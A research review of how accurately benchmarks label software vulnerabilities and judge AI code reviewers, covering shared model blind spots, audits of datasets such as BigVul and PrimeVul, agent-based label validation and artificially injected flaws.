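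A benchmark that checked only the location would have marked all eight correct, and one whose reference explanation contained the same mistaken diagnosis would have marked four of them correct. This shared misdiagnosis closely resembles the agreement on wrong multiple-choice answers in Kim and colleagues' study.

Two of the eight reviewers also help determine which diagnoses count as wrong, since Claude Opus 5.5 is the judge and Claude Sonnet 5 drafted most of the reference explanations. Yang and colleagues compared Opus's verdicts with those of an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. They also checked 50 verdicts by hand, with help from a language model. They sided with both judges in all 25 cases where the judges agreed, and with Opus in 21 of the 25 where the judges disagreed.

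Switching the judge to Opus didn't favour the Claude reviewers. It added eight detections for GPT-6 sol and six for GPT-6 luna, but only one each for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Neither Claude reviewer leads the ranking, so any favouritism is too weak to put one on top. But both judges are Claude models, and finding no errors in 25 of their agreements is consistent with a shared error rate of up to about 11%. A judge from another company, using human-written references, would be a much better test.

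### Three reviewers on Airbnb's own flaws

At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had three models review the pull request that introduced a known flaw and, as a separate task, search the repository as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers with access to the vulnerability report. The table shows the share of flaws each model found before anyone tuned its instructions, with 95% confidence intervals.

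| Reviewer | Pull request (40 flaws) | Repository (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38–67%) | 61.2% (47–74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20–48%) | 71.4% (58–82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9–32%) | 36.7% (25–51%) |

GPT-5.5 leads on pull requests and Sonnet on repositories, but neither gap between the two is statistically significant, and the samples are too small for this to be good evidence of complementary strengths. Of the comparisons the researchers tested, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, which could have raised its scores on both tasks even though it did not come first on repositories. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure this effect.

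In three repository cases, the flaw was an unsafe way of loading YAML, a common format for configuration files. With the default settings of the Java library SnakeYAML, a malicious file can make the program run an attacker's code. The records of each model's actions show that GPT-5.5 opened the right file all three times but reported nothing, while Sonnet searched for this kind of pattern and flagged it.

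Reports from outside the model exposed this blind spot. If GPT-5.5 had labelled these files from the code alone, it would presumably have called them safe, and its failure to flag them would then have counted as correct. Sonnet, which is from another model family, would have caught the mistake if it had been the labeller.

GPT-5.5 can also correct Sonnet's mistakes. In one case, both models identified code that bypassed an authorisation check. Sonnet described it as unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

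All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw: faulty business logic and resource exhaustion, outdated dependencies with known vulnerabilities, exposure of sensitive data fields, and attacks that pass through several services. Some of these misses reflect missing information rather than a shared weakness in reasoning. The code doesn't show which data fields are for internal use only, and recognising a vulnerable dependency requires an up-to-date database of known flaws.

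Not every miss reflects a lack of knowledge. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus returned an empty report without opening any files. A labeller that stops this early will mark small, harmless-looking changes as safe, whatever model family it belongs to.

### Models reviewing their own code

In the self-review test by Blain and Noiseux, models recognised 70 of 89 flaws in programs they had written. This suggests that shared habits aren't the whole explanation, because if they were, a model should be especially bad at reviewing its own code. The researchers had found the flaws with Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. A typical example is a C program that reserves room for `n` four-byte integers without checking the multiplication for overflow. If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the 32-bit result wraps around and the program reserves only four bytes.

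All seven models in a larger sample produced this pattern, so models make some of the same mistakes when writing code, even if they can often recognise them in a review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring whether authorship matters by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the code writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. GPT-4o missed 33% of its own flaws. The ratio would be 1 if it also missed 33% of other flaws, meaning authorship makes no difference, and 3 if it missed only 11%.

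The test also provides little evidence about subtle flaws in large projects, because it used short programs, older models and a few kinds of flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool. In their comparison, six conventional code-analysis tools together flagged only two of 90 flaws that Z3 had proved. As Ghanem says, the weakness of such tools is their coverage rather than their independence. They don't learn their rules from the same data as a language model, but a tool that doesn't check for a kind of flaw can't reveal that a model has missed it.

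### Hard cases and complementary strengths

Models can miss the same flaw because it is hard to find, so joint misses don't prove that they share a blind spot from training. If 30 of SecPRBench's 265 flaws were so hard that each reviewer had only a 5% chance of finding any one of them, eight reviewers whose errors were independent would still all miss the same 20 or so.

People also find the same cases hard. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Ghanem reports that 48 such programs often failed together, mainly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Even so, taking a majority vote among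 three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so voting still corrected many of the individual programs' mistakes.

SecPRBench provides evidence both that models share mistakes and that using several models helps. Grok, the best reviewer, missed 58 flaws, and GPT-6 sol and GLM together found 31 of them. Far fewer than the remaining 27 would have been missed by all three if their mistakes were independent, but recovering over half of Grok's misses is still a substantial gain.

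Not all of that gain comes from the difference between families, because a second attempt by the same model may also find something new. Yang and colleagues ran each reviewer only once per task, but when they ran two models in a second harness, GPT-5.6 sol's result changed on 40 of 265 tasks and Opus 5.5's on 42 of 260. To isolate the benefit of a different family, someone would have to compare a second model with a second run of the first.

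A flaw that both the labeller and the reviewer miss inflates the score whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If one model family lacks a piece of knowledge, as GPT-5.5 apparently did with YAML, a model from another family can supply it. If the flaw is hard for every model, a second model mostly adds false confidence, and the label has to come from other evidence, such as an input that triggers the flaw or a report by someone who exploited it.

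I think these results suggest that a model from a different family is worth using if little accuracy is lost, but that using one doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

### Whether reviewers need an external specification

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular when the reviewer sees only the code, because it can compare the code with its own expectations but not with what the author or customer intended. Using a very different model as the reviewer makes the two models' errors less alike, but the reviewer still needs an external specification of what the program should do. Zietsman favours executable specifications, which are tests written in advance to define the required behaviour.

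In three small experiments, Zietsman planted bugs in short functions and had models review each one five times. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. It did worse on bugs that break field-specific conventions. It never noticed that a financial function used the wrong method to interpolate interest rates, and each time it raised a different concern instead.

The last experiment used four models, two of them from the Claude family. One function swapped the reserve-fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, while Claude's responses presented the swapped values as the official rule. None of the four models ever caught a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Using a model from a different family therefore helped with one gap in knowledge but not the other. The specification tests caught every bug, which was almost certain because Zietsman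 had written them for those bugs.

Airbnb's results support the argument when it is applied to flaws that depend on local rules. Adding more models, however different, does not reveal which fields a company considers internal. The lower recall on logic errors in SecPRBench is also consistent with the argument, since what counts as a logic error often depends on what the program was meant to do.

The argument is too strong for many other vulnerabilities. A program that writes past the end of a buffer is wrong whatever its author intended, so the rules of the programming language already provide an external standard. The SecPRBench reviewers received no separate specification, and the best of them still found 78% of the flaws. In many of their misses, the reviewers described the code's behavior incorrectly, which a specification wouldn't necessarily correct.

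A specification can omit an attack that its writers didn't think of, and the coding-agent experiment suggests that an ambiguous passage can lead several models into the same mistake. Using confirmed vulnerability reports as the answer key avoids part of this problem, because each report records a flaw that someone found, whether or not anyone had written a rule against it.

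## How accurate vulnerability labels on real code changes are

Many wrong vulnerability labels arise when dataset builders infer which code was vulnerable from the change that fixed it. Most large datasets label single functions. For each function that a fix changed, the builders decide whether the old version was vulnerable, using simple rules, language models or, most recently, tests that run the program.

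### Rules that label every changed function

BigVul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ code, contains fixes collected through CVE records and uses the simplest labelling rule. It labels the old version of every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, and the other functions in the same files as safe.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels by hand and found 38 (54%) correct. Of the 32 wrong labels, 15 came from tracing a vulnerability record to the wrong commit. Nine were on supporting edits, such as a changed parameter, and eight were on edits unrelated to the flaw, such as replacing a number with a named constant of the same value.

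They also checked 70 labels from each of two other datasets of real code. In Devign, whose creators first had people pick out the security fixes, 80% of the labels were correct. Only 29% were correct in D2A, where the labels come from a static analyser, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it.

Two later audits were less favourable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul, a larger dataset that follows a similar rule. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 24% of the Devign labels in a sample of 50 were correct. The table also shows the BigVul and DiverseVul figures that the second paper quotes from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's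 creators.

| Correct "vulnerable" labels | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% |

The samples are small, but chance alone can't explain a range from 24% to 80% for Devign. The auditors used different criteria. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Ding and colleagues required the function itself to contain the flaw, so they counted a label as wrong if the flaw was spread over several functions. People who apply the same criteria also disagree. Two researchers in the Croft audit labelled each function independently, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

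To address these problems, Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, from four older ones using two stricter labeling rules. The first labels a function as vulnerable only if it is the only function a security fix changed. The second requires the official description of the flaw to name the function, or to name its file if the fix changed nothing else in that file. In samples of 50 labels, 86% were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second.

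PrimeVul leaves out every commit that fits neither rule, so it is less likely to include flaws whose repair involved several functions. Its labels are more accurate partly because they cover a narrower range of flaws.

Detectors did far worse on PrimeVul than on BigVul. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on BigVul, it had an F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of 68%. The same model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised this only to 18%. Better labels explain only part of the drop, because Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and tested on newer code than they trained on. StarCoder2 is now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

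All of these accuracy figures are for "vulnerable" labels. Croft and colleagues didn't audit the "safe" labels, because nothing can reliably confirm that code has no flaw. They did find some identical functions in BigVul with both labels. The function was labeled "safe" because one fix left it untouched, but a later fix showed that it had already been vulnerable.

### Why a function's text is often not enough

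Risse and colleagues also asked whether anyone could judge these functions without seeing the rest of the program. One of their examples is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. Its core is a division:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. As with `read_packet`, the callers may already make sure it never is. The real function has a CVE ID, so at least one caller must have let a zero through, but you can't tell that from the function alone.

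Risse and colleagues studied functions labeled vulnerable and functions labeled safe. For more than 90% of each group, they couldn't decide from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. Many "safe" functions would be vulnerable if some caller passed them the wrong values.

Detectors still get high scores on these datasets, but high scores are possible without detecting any flaws. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, which don't capture how the code works, and it did about as well as the leading detectors.

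A language model that labels isolated functions also has to guess what the callers do. A reviewer model that sees only the same function has to guess too, and if the two models behave similarly, their guesses will often match.

Choosing fixes that change only one function doesn't solve this. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes cases from PrimeVul where the fix looks trivial, but recognising the flaw requires knowing what other functions do, sometimes while running at the same time. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no label with findings that state the conditions under which they apply. For the example above, a finding could be "division by zero if a caller passes `num_splits` = 0". A tester can compare such a finding with the evidence for a known flaw, and count how many findings someone has to read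 to confirm one.

### Language models that pick out the real fixes

A language model can use information that simple rules ignore, such as the purpose of a change. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used one to filter 43,029 function changes from commits whose messages contained security keywords. Many of these commits had nothing to do with security, including one that matched the keyword "attack" but was about attacking peaceful towns in a computer game.

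Simple rules first removed test code. For each remaining function, the model received the old and new versions, the commit message and the other functions in the commit. The model then scored the function from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a vulnerability fix). Raising the minimum score for inclusion makes the dataset smaller and cleaner.

| Minimum score | Functions kept | Correct labels | Share of real fixes kept (estimate) |
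|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43,029 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Without the filter, about 12,350 of the 43,029 changes (28.7%) are real fixes. About 7,430 of these remain at a minimum score of 3, so the filter discards roughly 40% of the real fixes along with most of the false ones.

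The 90.6% comes from a random sample of 487 changes that Li, Zhang and colleagues labelled themselves. Only about 93 would have reached a score of 3, so the figure could easily be six points too high or too low. It also measures whether a change fixed a vulnerability, which is an easier question than whether the old function was vulnerable on its own.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 82% on another 775 changes with human labels, ahead of the newer GPT-4o (75%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71%). Asking GPT-4 for a plain yes or no instead of a score lowered its F1 score to 75%, and withholding the other functions in the commit lowered it to 78%. The human labels weren't perfect either, since the two people who labelled each change sometimes disagreed (kappa of 0.68).

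This kind of labeller should share fewer errors with a reviewer than one that looks for flaws in the old code, because it is given the repair. But if it doesn't classify some kind of repair as a security fix, the flaws repaired that way get low scores and drop out of the data. Airbnb's filter creates the same risk because it kept only flaws that a model could detect when given the report.

Training on the filtered data helped a little. GraphCodeBERT, a small code model, was 62% accurate on SVEN, a small hand-labelled dataset, compared with 52% after training on the unfiltered data. On PrimeVul, its accuracy was 55% with the filtered data and 52% with the unfiltered data. Guessing would give 50% on these tests. The model did best on CleanVul's own test data, with 69%. This may be partly because it learned the labeller's habits, but that test code is also more similar to the training code.

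### How much the choice of labeller matters for training

Tran and colleagues also found small differences between the models trained on their 28 datasets. The best combination for deciding which commits are vulnerable was manual fix labels with V-SZZ tracing, but even then the correlation between the models' verdicts and the test labels was only 0.051, where 1 would be perfect. Replacing the manual labels with strict rules gave practically the same result, while replacing them with keyword matching lowered the correlation to 0.035.

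The differences were clearer when the models ranked commits for inspection. A team that inspected between 5% and 20% of all commits would find 39% of the vulnerable ones using models trained on the manual labels, and 33% using models trained on the keyword labels. All 28 datasets included the available manual labels, so the comparison understates how much worse automatic labels would be on their own.

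For locating faulty lines, strict rules for the fixes combined with model-assisted tracing got the top score, 0.398, but manual labels with V-SZZ matched it. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct line, so a model that always ranked its first correct line second would get 0.5. The test counted a line as faulty only if the fix later deleted or changed it. This excluded flaws whose fix only adds lines, where model-assisted tracing would be expected to have its main advantage.

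Language models also make mistakes when identifying bug fixes in general. In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the message and diff of each commit and asked whether the commit fixed a bug of any kind. The reference labels came from 34 Java projects in which people had checked which issue reports described bugs.

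The best model, Mistral Small 3.2, found 75% of the fixes, and 57% of its fix labels were correct. Keyword matching found 39% of the fixes, and 44% of its labels were correct. The true precision is probably higher, because the reference data doesn't count a commit as a fix unless someone linked it to a bug report. Larger models weren't consistently better. Mistral, with 24 billion parameters, had a slightly higher F1 score (0.65) than a model with 122 billion (0.62).

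König and colleagues also tested the models on three datasets that contain only bug fixes, and the ranking almost reversed. CodeGemma labels nearly every commit as a fix, so its F1 score was above 0.99 on all three datasets but only 0.40 on the Java data, which includes other kinds of commits. A test without negative examples therefore can't show whether a labeller can tell fixes from other commits.

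König and colleagues used Mistral, with a more cautious prompt, to label 389,567 commits. It labeled 79,696 of them as fixes. At the prompt's measured precision of 59%, up to 33,000 of those labels could be wrong, which is why they call the result a "silver standard". Anyone who traces these fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs will carry the errors over.

### Testing a label by running the code

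A triggering input is the strongest evidence on the ladder that Nong and colleagues describe, but until recently, producing one for every label in a large dataset took too much work. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave this work to an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.

The agent rebuilds the program as it was just before and just after the fix. It studies the change, writes an input that should expose the flaw, runs it, and adjusts the input until it works or the agent reaches a stopping point. If an input works, the agent runs it again on both versions. To confirm a label, the agent must show that the labelled function itself causes the failure.

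The agent needs more than a failed attack to reject a label. It must save the attack and the full logs, show that both the function and the disputed lines ran, and use a detection method that could have detected the flaw. It must also record how widely it searched, test the complete original function, and explain from the source code why the function isn't at fault.

The listed fix for CVE-2019-11922, a vulnerability in the compression library zstd, changed four functions, so BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. Three of the changes only added debugging messages.

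The agent worked out that the fourth function, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, could write a byte to the output buffer without checking for space. Its first test program itself performed the faulty write, so the crash was not evidence of a bug in zstd. The agent then tried many buffer sizes, with 40 kinds of input and 19 compression levels, looking for a case where the buffer was full when the function wrote the byte.

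The old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer when given an input made for that case. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory access, located the write in `ZSTD_buildCTable`. The fixed version reported that the buffer was too small and stopped safely.

The other three functions also ran, including their changed lines, without causing a fault. One of them calls `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but the call alone doesn't make it responsible. The agent therefore confirmed one label and rejected three. The CVE record was also partly wrong. It describes the flaw as a race condition (an error that depends on timing), but the agent found a missing size check.

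### Results for 35,849 labels

Zhang and Chen applied this method to every "vulnerable" label in three datasets. Each label took about 20 minutes of agent time and cost about $1.70, for a total of $60,000.

| Outcome | BigVul (10,900) | PrimeVul (6,004) | DiverseVul (18,945) | All (35,849) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
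| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

If the agent's decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of all the labels are correct, depending on how many of the unresolved labels are correct. The results for BigVul and PrimeVul fit well with earlier human audits, in which Risse and colleagues found 39% of BigVul's labels correct and Ding and colleagues found 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's correct.

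Two people, both authors on the paper, reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions without knowing what the agent had decided. Depending on the dataset, they agreed with 90% to 92% of the confirmations and 93% to 99% of the corrections. In one case they rejected, the fault had occurred before the labelled function received the input. But the reviewers worked from evidence the agent had collected, so they were unlikely to find a flaw the agent hadn't tried to attack.

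Zhang and Chen therefore also compared the agent's decisions with labels from the earlier human audits. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, or 77.2%. Expected agreement by chance was 49.5%, so kappa is (77.2 − 49.5) / (100 − 49.5) = 0.55. The two human audits also had a kappa of 0.55 with each other on the 70 functions they both covered. The agent's kappa was 0.50 with Risse and colleagues on DiverseVul, but only 0.36 with Croft and colleagues on BigVul.

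Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In 17 of the 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul, the agent confirmed a defect in a function they had called secure. In ten of those cases, they had decided that the commit wasn't a security fix. The agent confirms any security-relevant defect it can trigger in the function, even if it isn't the reported one. The comparison also leaves out functions the agent couldn't decide on, which are presumably harder on average.

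### What the wrong labels had done to detector scores

Zhang and Chen used the corrected labels to rescore five detectors that had been trained on the original ones. F1 fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul.

LineVul, which uses a small code language model, lost points because its precision on BigVul fell from 91% to 47%. Its recall hardly changed, at 81% before and 82% after. For every 100 functions it correctly flagged, it also flagged about 82 whose "vulnerable" labels the audit had rejected.

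LineVul had apparently learned to flag functions that security fixes tend to change, whether or not they contain a flaw, and the original test counted those flags as correct. I think this is the clearest evidence so far that a shared labelling error can inflate a security score, although the labeller here was a simple rule and not a language model. Memorisation may explain some of the inflation, since Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared word for word in the training data.

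Retraining on the corrected labels improved F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, measured on test sets with corrected labels. But when Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions from the BigVul test set, four of the five retrained detectors did worse than the originals, perhaps because the corrected labels gave them fewer vulnerable examples to learn from. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

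### What a failed run leaves open

When the agent triggers a flaw, the evidence comes from outside the model, as it does with SecPRBench's replayed inputs. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the flaw may need an input the agent didn't try. One BigVul entry contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and those lines ran without a fault because the invalid memory access was in the missing part.

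Zhang and Chen sensibly leave such cases undecided. But they also exclude undecided cases from the corrected datasets, so a flaw that the agent can't trigger is usually left out of the test. This can change which reviewer scores higher.

Suppose a set of code changes contains 160 memory errors and 40 missing permission checks. The agent triggers 144 of the memory errors but only ten of the missing checks, so the test contains 154 flaws. Two reviewers take it:

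| Reviewer | Memory errors found | Missing checks found | Recall on all 200 flaws | Recall on the 154 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 40% | 76% | 82% |
| B | 75% | 90% | 78% | 76% |

Reviewer B finds more of the flaws, but Reviewer A scores higher on the test. A has the same weakness as the agent, which the test mostly fails to detect. Any benchmark that relies on triggering inputs can have this problem, including SecPRBench, where such inputs determine most of the labels.

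The example uses permission checks because they are harder to test by running the program. AddressSanitizer detects an invalid write in any C program, but a program with a missing permission check runs normally and gives data to the wrong user. To detect this, the agent has to decide who should have had access, so the label again depends on the model's judgement. VulValidate allows such tests, but a model that fails to notice a missing check is unlikely to write a test for it.

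It is unclear whether this selection is large in practice. The three most common categories among the confirmed functions are all memory errors and cover about a third of those functions, but memory errors are common in C code anyway. Comparing the share of undecided labels across kinds of flaw would be more informative. Having people label a sample of the undecided cases would also help, particularly in DiverseVul, where almost a third of the labels are undecided.

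A "corrected" label means only that the function wasn't responsible for the flaw the agent tested. The function could still contain a different flaw. An attacker may not be able to reach a confirmed flaw, because the agent sometimes tests a function outside the full program. Zhang and Chen ran the agent only once per label, so they don't know how often a second run would give a different result.

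Most of the original "safe" labels remain untested. Zhang and Chen removed the contradictions they could find. Of the 25,807 distinct functions labeled "vulnerable", 2,707 were also labeled "safe" somewhere. The final dataset still has 521,701 "safe" functions and only 15,890 vulnerable ones. If a reviewer finds a real but unreported flaw in one of those "safe" functions, the test counts it as a false alarm.

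## Code changes written to contain a flaw

Instead of inferring labels from old fixes, a team can write the flaws itself. A person, a program or a language model takes working code, inserts a vulnerability and labels the result "vulnerable". Deleting the length check from the repaired `read_packet`, for example, produces an introducing change whose label the author knows in advance:

```diff
     size_t len = length_field(msg);
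-    if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;
     memcpy(buf, msg + 4, len);
```

Such a label is correct by construction if the author really did insert the flaw, but it establishes only that the flaw is present. The callers may still reject long messages, which would keep an attacker from reaching the overflow. The version before the change is also unsafe because it never compares `len` with `msg_len`, so an answer key that marks it "safe" counts a correct finding as a false alarm.

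A flaw can be hard to trigger even when it is known to be present. Magma, a benchmark for bug-finding tools, consists of working programs with real, previously fixed bugs inserted. According to Nong and colleagues, PBFuzz, a recent tool that searches for triggering inputs, triggered 57 of 129 Magma vulnerabilities, including 17 that no earlier tool had reached. The other 72 may need inputs that nobody has tried yet.

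### Hand-made suites and automatic injectors

The best-known older collection is the Juliet Test Suite from NIST, the US standards agency. According to *SecureCode* (Thornton, 2026), it contains more than 80,000 artificial test cases in C, C++ and Java, covering 118 CWE types. Each case demonstrates one type of flaw in isolation.

High scores on such suites turned out to be poor predictors of performance on real code. Nong and colleagues cite 2020 and 2021 comparisons of memory-error detectors in which artificial flaws were easier to detect than real ones and the ranking of the detectors reversed between suites. Recall for individual flaw categories ranged from 0% to 100%, so a detector's overall score depended heavily on which categories a suite contained.

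Juliet's code can also reveal which functions are vulnerable, because it calls them "bad" and the repaired ones "good". *SECODEPLT* (2024), which describes a later benchmark, had to delete the comments and replace such names with random strings before using Juliet to test language models.

Researchers built automatic injectors to produce more realistic flaws in large numbers. These tools learn patterns from known vulnerabilities and apply them to other code. One such tool, VinJ, produced 686,000 samples at 0.4 seconds each, but only 69% of them are vulnerable, so more than 200,000 have the wrong label. When a program writes the flawed code, calling a sample vulnerable "by construction" may mean only that the program tried to insert a flaw.

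Injectors also do worse on real code. One group of models that insert flaws by editing code was 79% accurate on synthetic programs and 10% on real ones. Early injectors could change only a single statement, but over 65% of the vulnerabilities in the largest real datasets require edits to several lines. Prompting a language model removes that restriction. Nong and colleagues report a success rate of 88% on real code for one such method, although the rate varies sharply with the type of flaw.

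### Artificial copies of real Java flaws

One way to test whether an artificial flaw resembles a real one is to compare how they fail the same tests. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) used flaws from an earlier project that had made this comparison. The project started from Vul4J, a set of Java vulnerabilities with tests that fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. The researchers used CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, to generate thousands of candidate flaws, then ran the tests on each. Only about 4% failed in the same way as the original vulnerability, including the error message.

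One example involves path traversal, where an attacker uses ".." to reach files outside the permitted folder. The developers' fix checks the finished path for "..". The artificial version checks the parameter's name instead, so the code still contains a security check but no longer stops the attack. The example looks realistic because a careless programmer could easily make this mistake.

The remaining 96% could be harmless edits, ordinary bugs or different vulnerabilities, because the tests detect only one specific failure. Current models should do much better than CodeBERT, so the 4% doesn't indicate their success rate, but it does show how many bad labels a team can end up with if it keeps every candidate.

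Garg and colleagues then asked 14 language models to repair 15 real flaws and 41 artificial ones, giving them only the vulnerable function. At least one model succeeded on 8 of the real flaws (53%) and 10 of the artificial ones (24%). They conclude that artificial flaws are harder for language models.

Most of this gap comes from the choice of flaws. Of the 41 artificial flaws, 23 are variants of three real vulnerabilities, and no model could repair the originals either. One of the three originals needs a change to a build file that the models were not given. Without these three vulnerabilities and their variants, the models repaired 8 of 12 real flaws and 10 of 18 artificial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

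### Several flaws in one file

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to plant the flaws in a much larger test. They took 1,000 long source files from GitHub in each of four programming languages. Qwen2.5-32B read each file and listed which of the 25 most dangerous CWE types someone could plausibly introduce there. It then rewrote the file to contain one, three, five or nine of those flaws, which gave about 16,000 vulnerable files. Five models, including Qwen2.5-32B, had to name every type of flaw in each file.

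The table shows recall for the model that planted the flaws and for Llama 3.3 70B, which Pushkar and colleagues rate best overall.

| Flaws requested per file | C: Llama | C: Qwen2.5-32B | Python: Llama | Python: Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 70% | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 62% | 24% | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | 54% | 21% | 51% | 40% |
| 9 | 46% | 15% | 59% | 45% |

Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models stop looking after they have found a few flaws. That may be right, but they describe no check that Qwen inserted everything it was asked to. If it inserted only five of nine requested flaws, a reviewer that found all five would have a measured recall of 56%. The Python results also raise this suspicion. Four of the models found between 47% and 55% of the single flaws in Python, although their recall for C ranged from 70% to 94%. One explanation is that about half of the Python flaws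 were missing or had the wrong type. (The fifth model's Python figures are identical to its C figures, which looks like a copying error.)

Qwen planted the flaws, yet it had the lowest recall of the five models in almost every setting. This is some evidence against a large self-bias when a model looks for flaws it wrote.

The benchmark treats the original GitHub code as free of flaws, so, as Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge, it penalises a reviewer for finding a real flaw that was already there. This hardly affected the scores, because precision was close to 100% in almost every setting. Such high precision is surprising for long files of ordinary code, where a reviewer would normally find other problems or raise some false alarms. Perhaps the planted flaws stood out from the code around them. Pushkar and colleagues warn that rewriting can leave traces, such as a sudden change of style,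 that a model could learn to recognise.

### Checked seeds and cautious mutations

The benchmark in *SECODEPLT* avoids many of these problems by giving the language model much less freedom. It starts with about 1,600 "seed" examples that people wrote or validated, covering 44 types of flaw. The builders wrote the Python seeds, adapted the Java seeds from Juliet, and took the C and C++ seeds from ARVO, a collection of real vulnerabilities with inputs that trigger them.

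Each seed has a vulnerable version, a repaired version and tests for both. A language model rewords the task description and makes small changes to the code. It may rename variables and functions or reorder instructions whose order doesn't matter, but it may not change the logic. The builders then run both versions. Both must work as intended, and only the repaired one may pass the security tests. The builders also reject samples that are too similar to their seed. This process expanded the benchmark to about 5,900 samples.

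When a sample passes, its label is backed by a test run, which is much stronger evidence than the author's intention. But the mutations add no new kinds of flaw. Up to ten samples come from one seed, so a reviewer that doesn't understand the seed will probably miss the flaw in all of them. For estimating recall, the benchmark is therefore closer to 1,600 independent examples than to 5,900.

The rankings reversed again when six models had to say whether a piece of code was vulnerable and name the type of flaw. OpenAI's o4-mini was the best on the hand-written Python code, with an F1 score of 0.65, but scored only 0.20 on the real C and C++ code. GPT-4o came fifth on Python with 0.38 and first on C and C++ with 0.36. The programming languages and the amount of surrounding code also differ, so the origin of the flaws may not explain the reversal. Even so, a team that chose its reviewer using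 the Python results would have passed over the best model for C and C++.

### Generated examples for rare kinds of flaw

Writing flawed code changes deliberately is most useful where real examples are scarce. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) combined seven public datasets and found only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords and keys (CWE-798). The most common of the 25 most dangerous vulnerability types had 166 times as many. Models trained repeatedly on model output tend to lose such rare types, but a generator can write more examples of them on request.

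Their generator runs a language model in four roles. The first invents an application and a way to attack it, the second writes code with the requested flaw, the third finds and repairs the flaw, and the fourth compares the two versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the examples, and GPT-4o then checked each pair. Any flaw that the model in these roles can't recognise is dropped because it never gets a correct repair.

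Li, Bui and colleagues used this generator to fill the gaps in BenchVul, a test set with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of the 25 types. The first author reviewed every pair. Seven other researchers then examined a random sample of 275 pairs, both mined and generated, and judged 253 (92%) correct.

They also built a training set, TitanVul. Language models examined fixes from the seven public datasets in three roles: one assessed each fix, another criticised the assessment, and the last gave a final score. This reduced about 305,000 candidate pairs, many of them duplicates, to 38,863. The table shows how accurately UniXcoder, a small code model, separated vulnerable from repaired functions after training on different data. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

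| Training data | Held-out part of the same data | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| All seven datasets, without duplicates | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |
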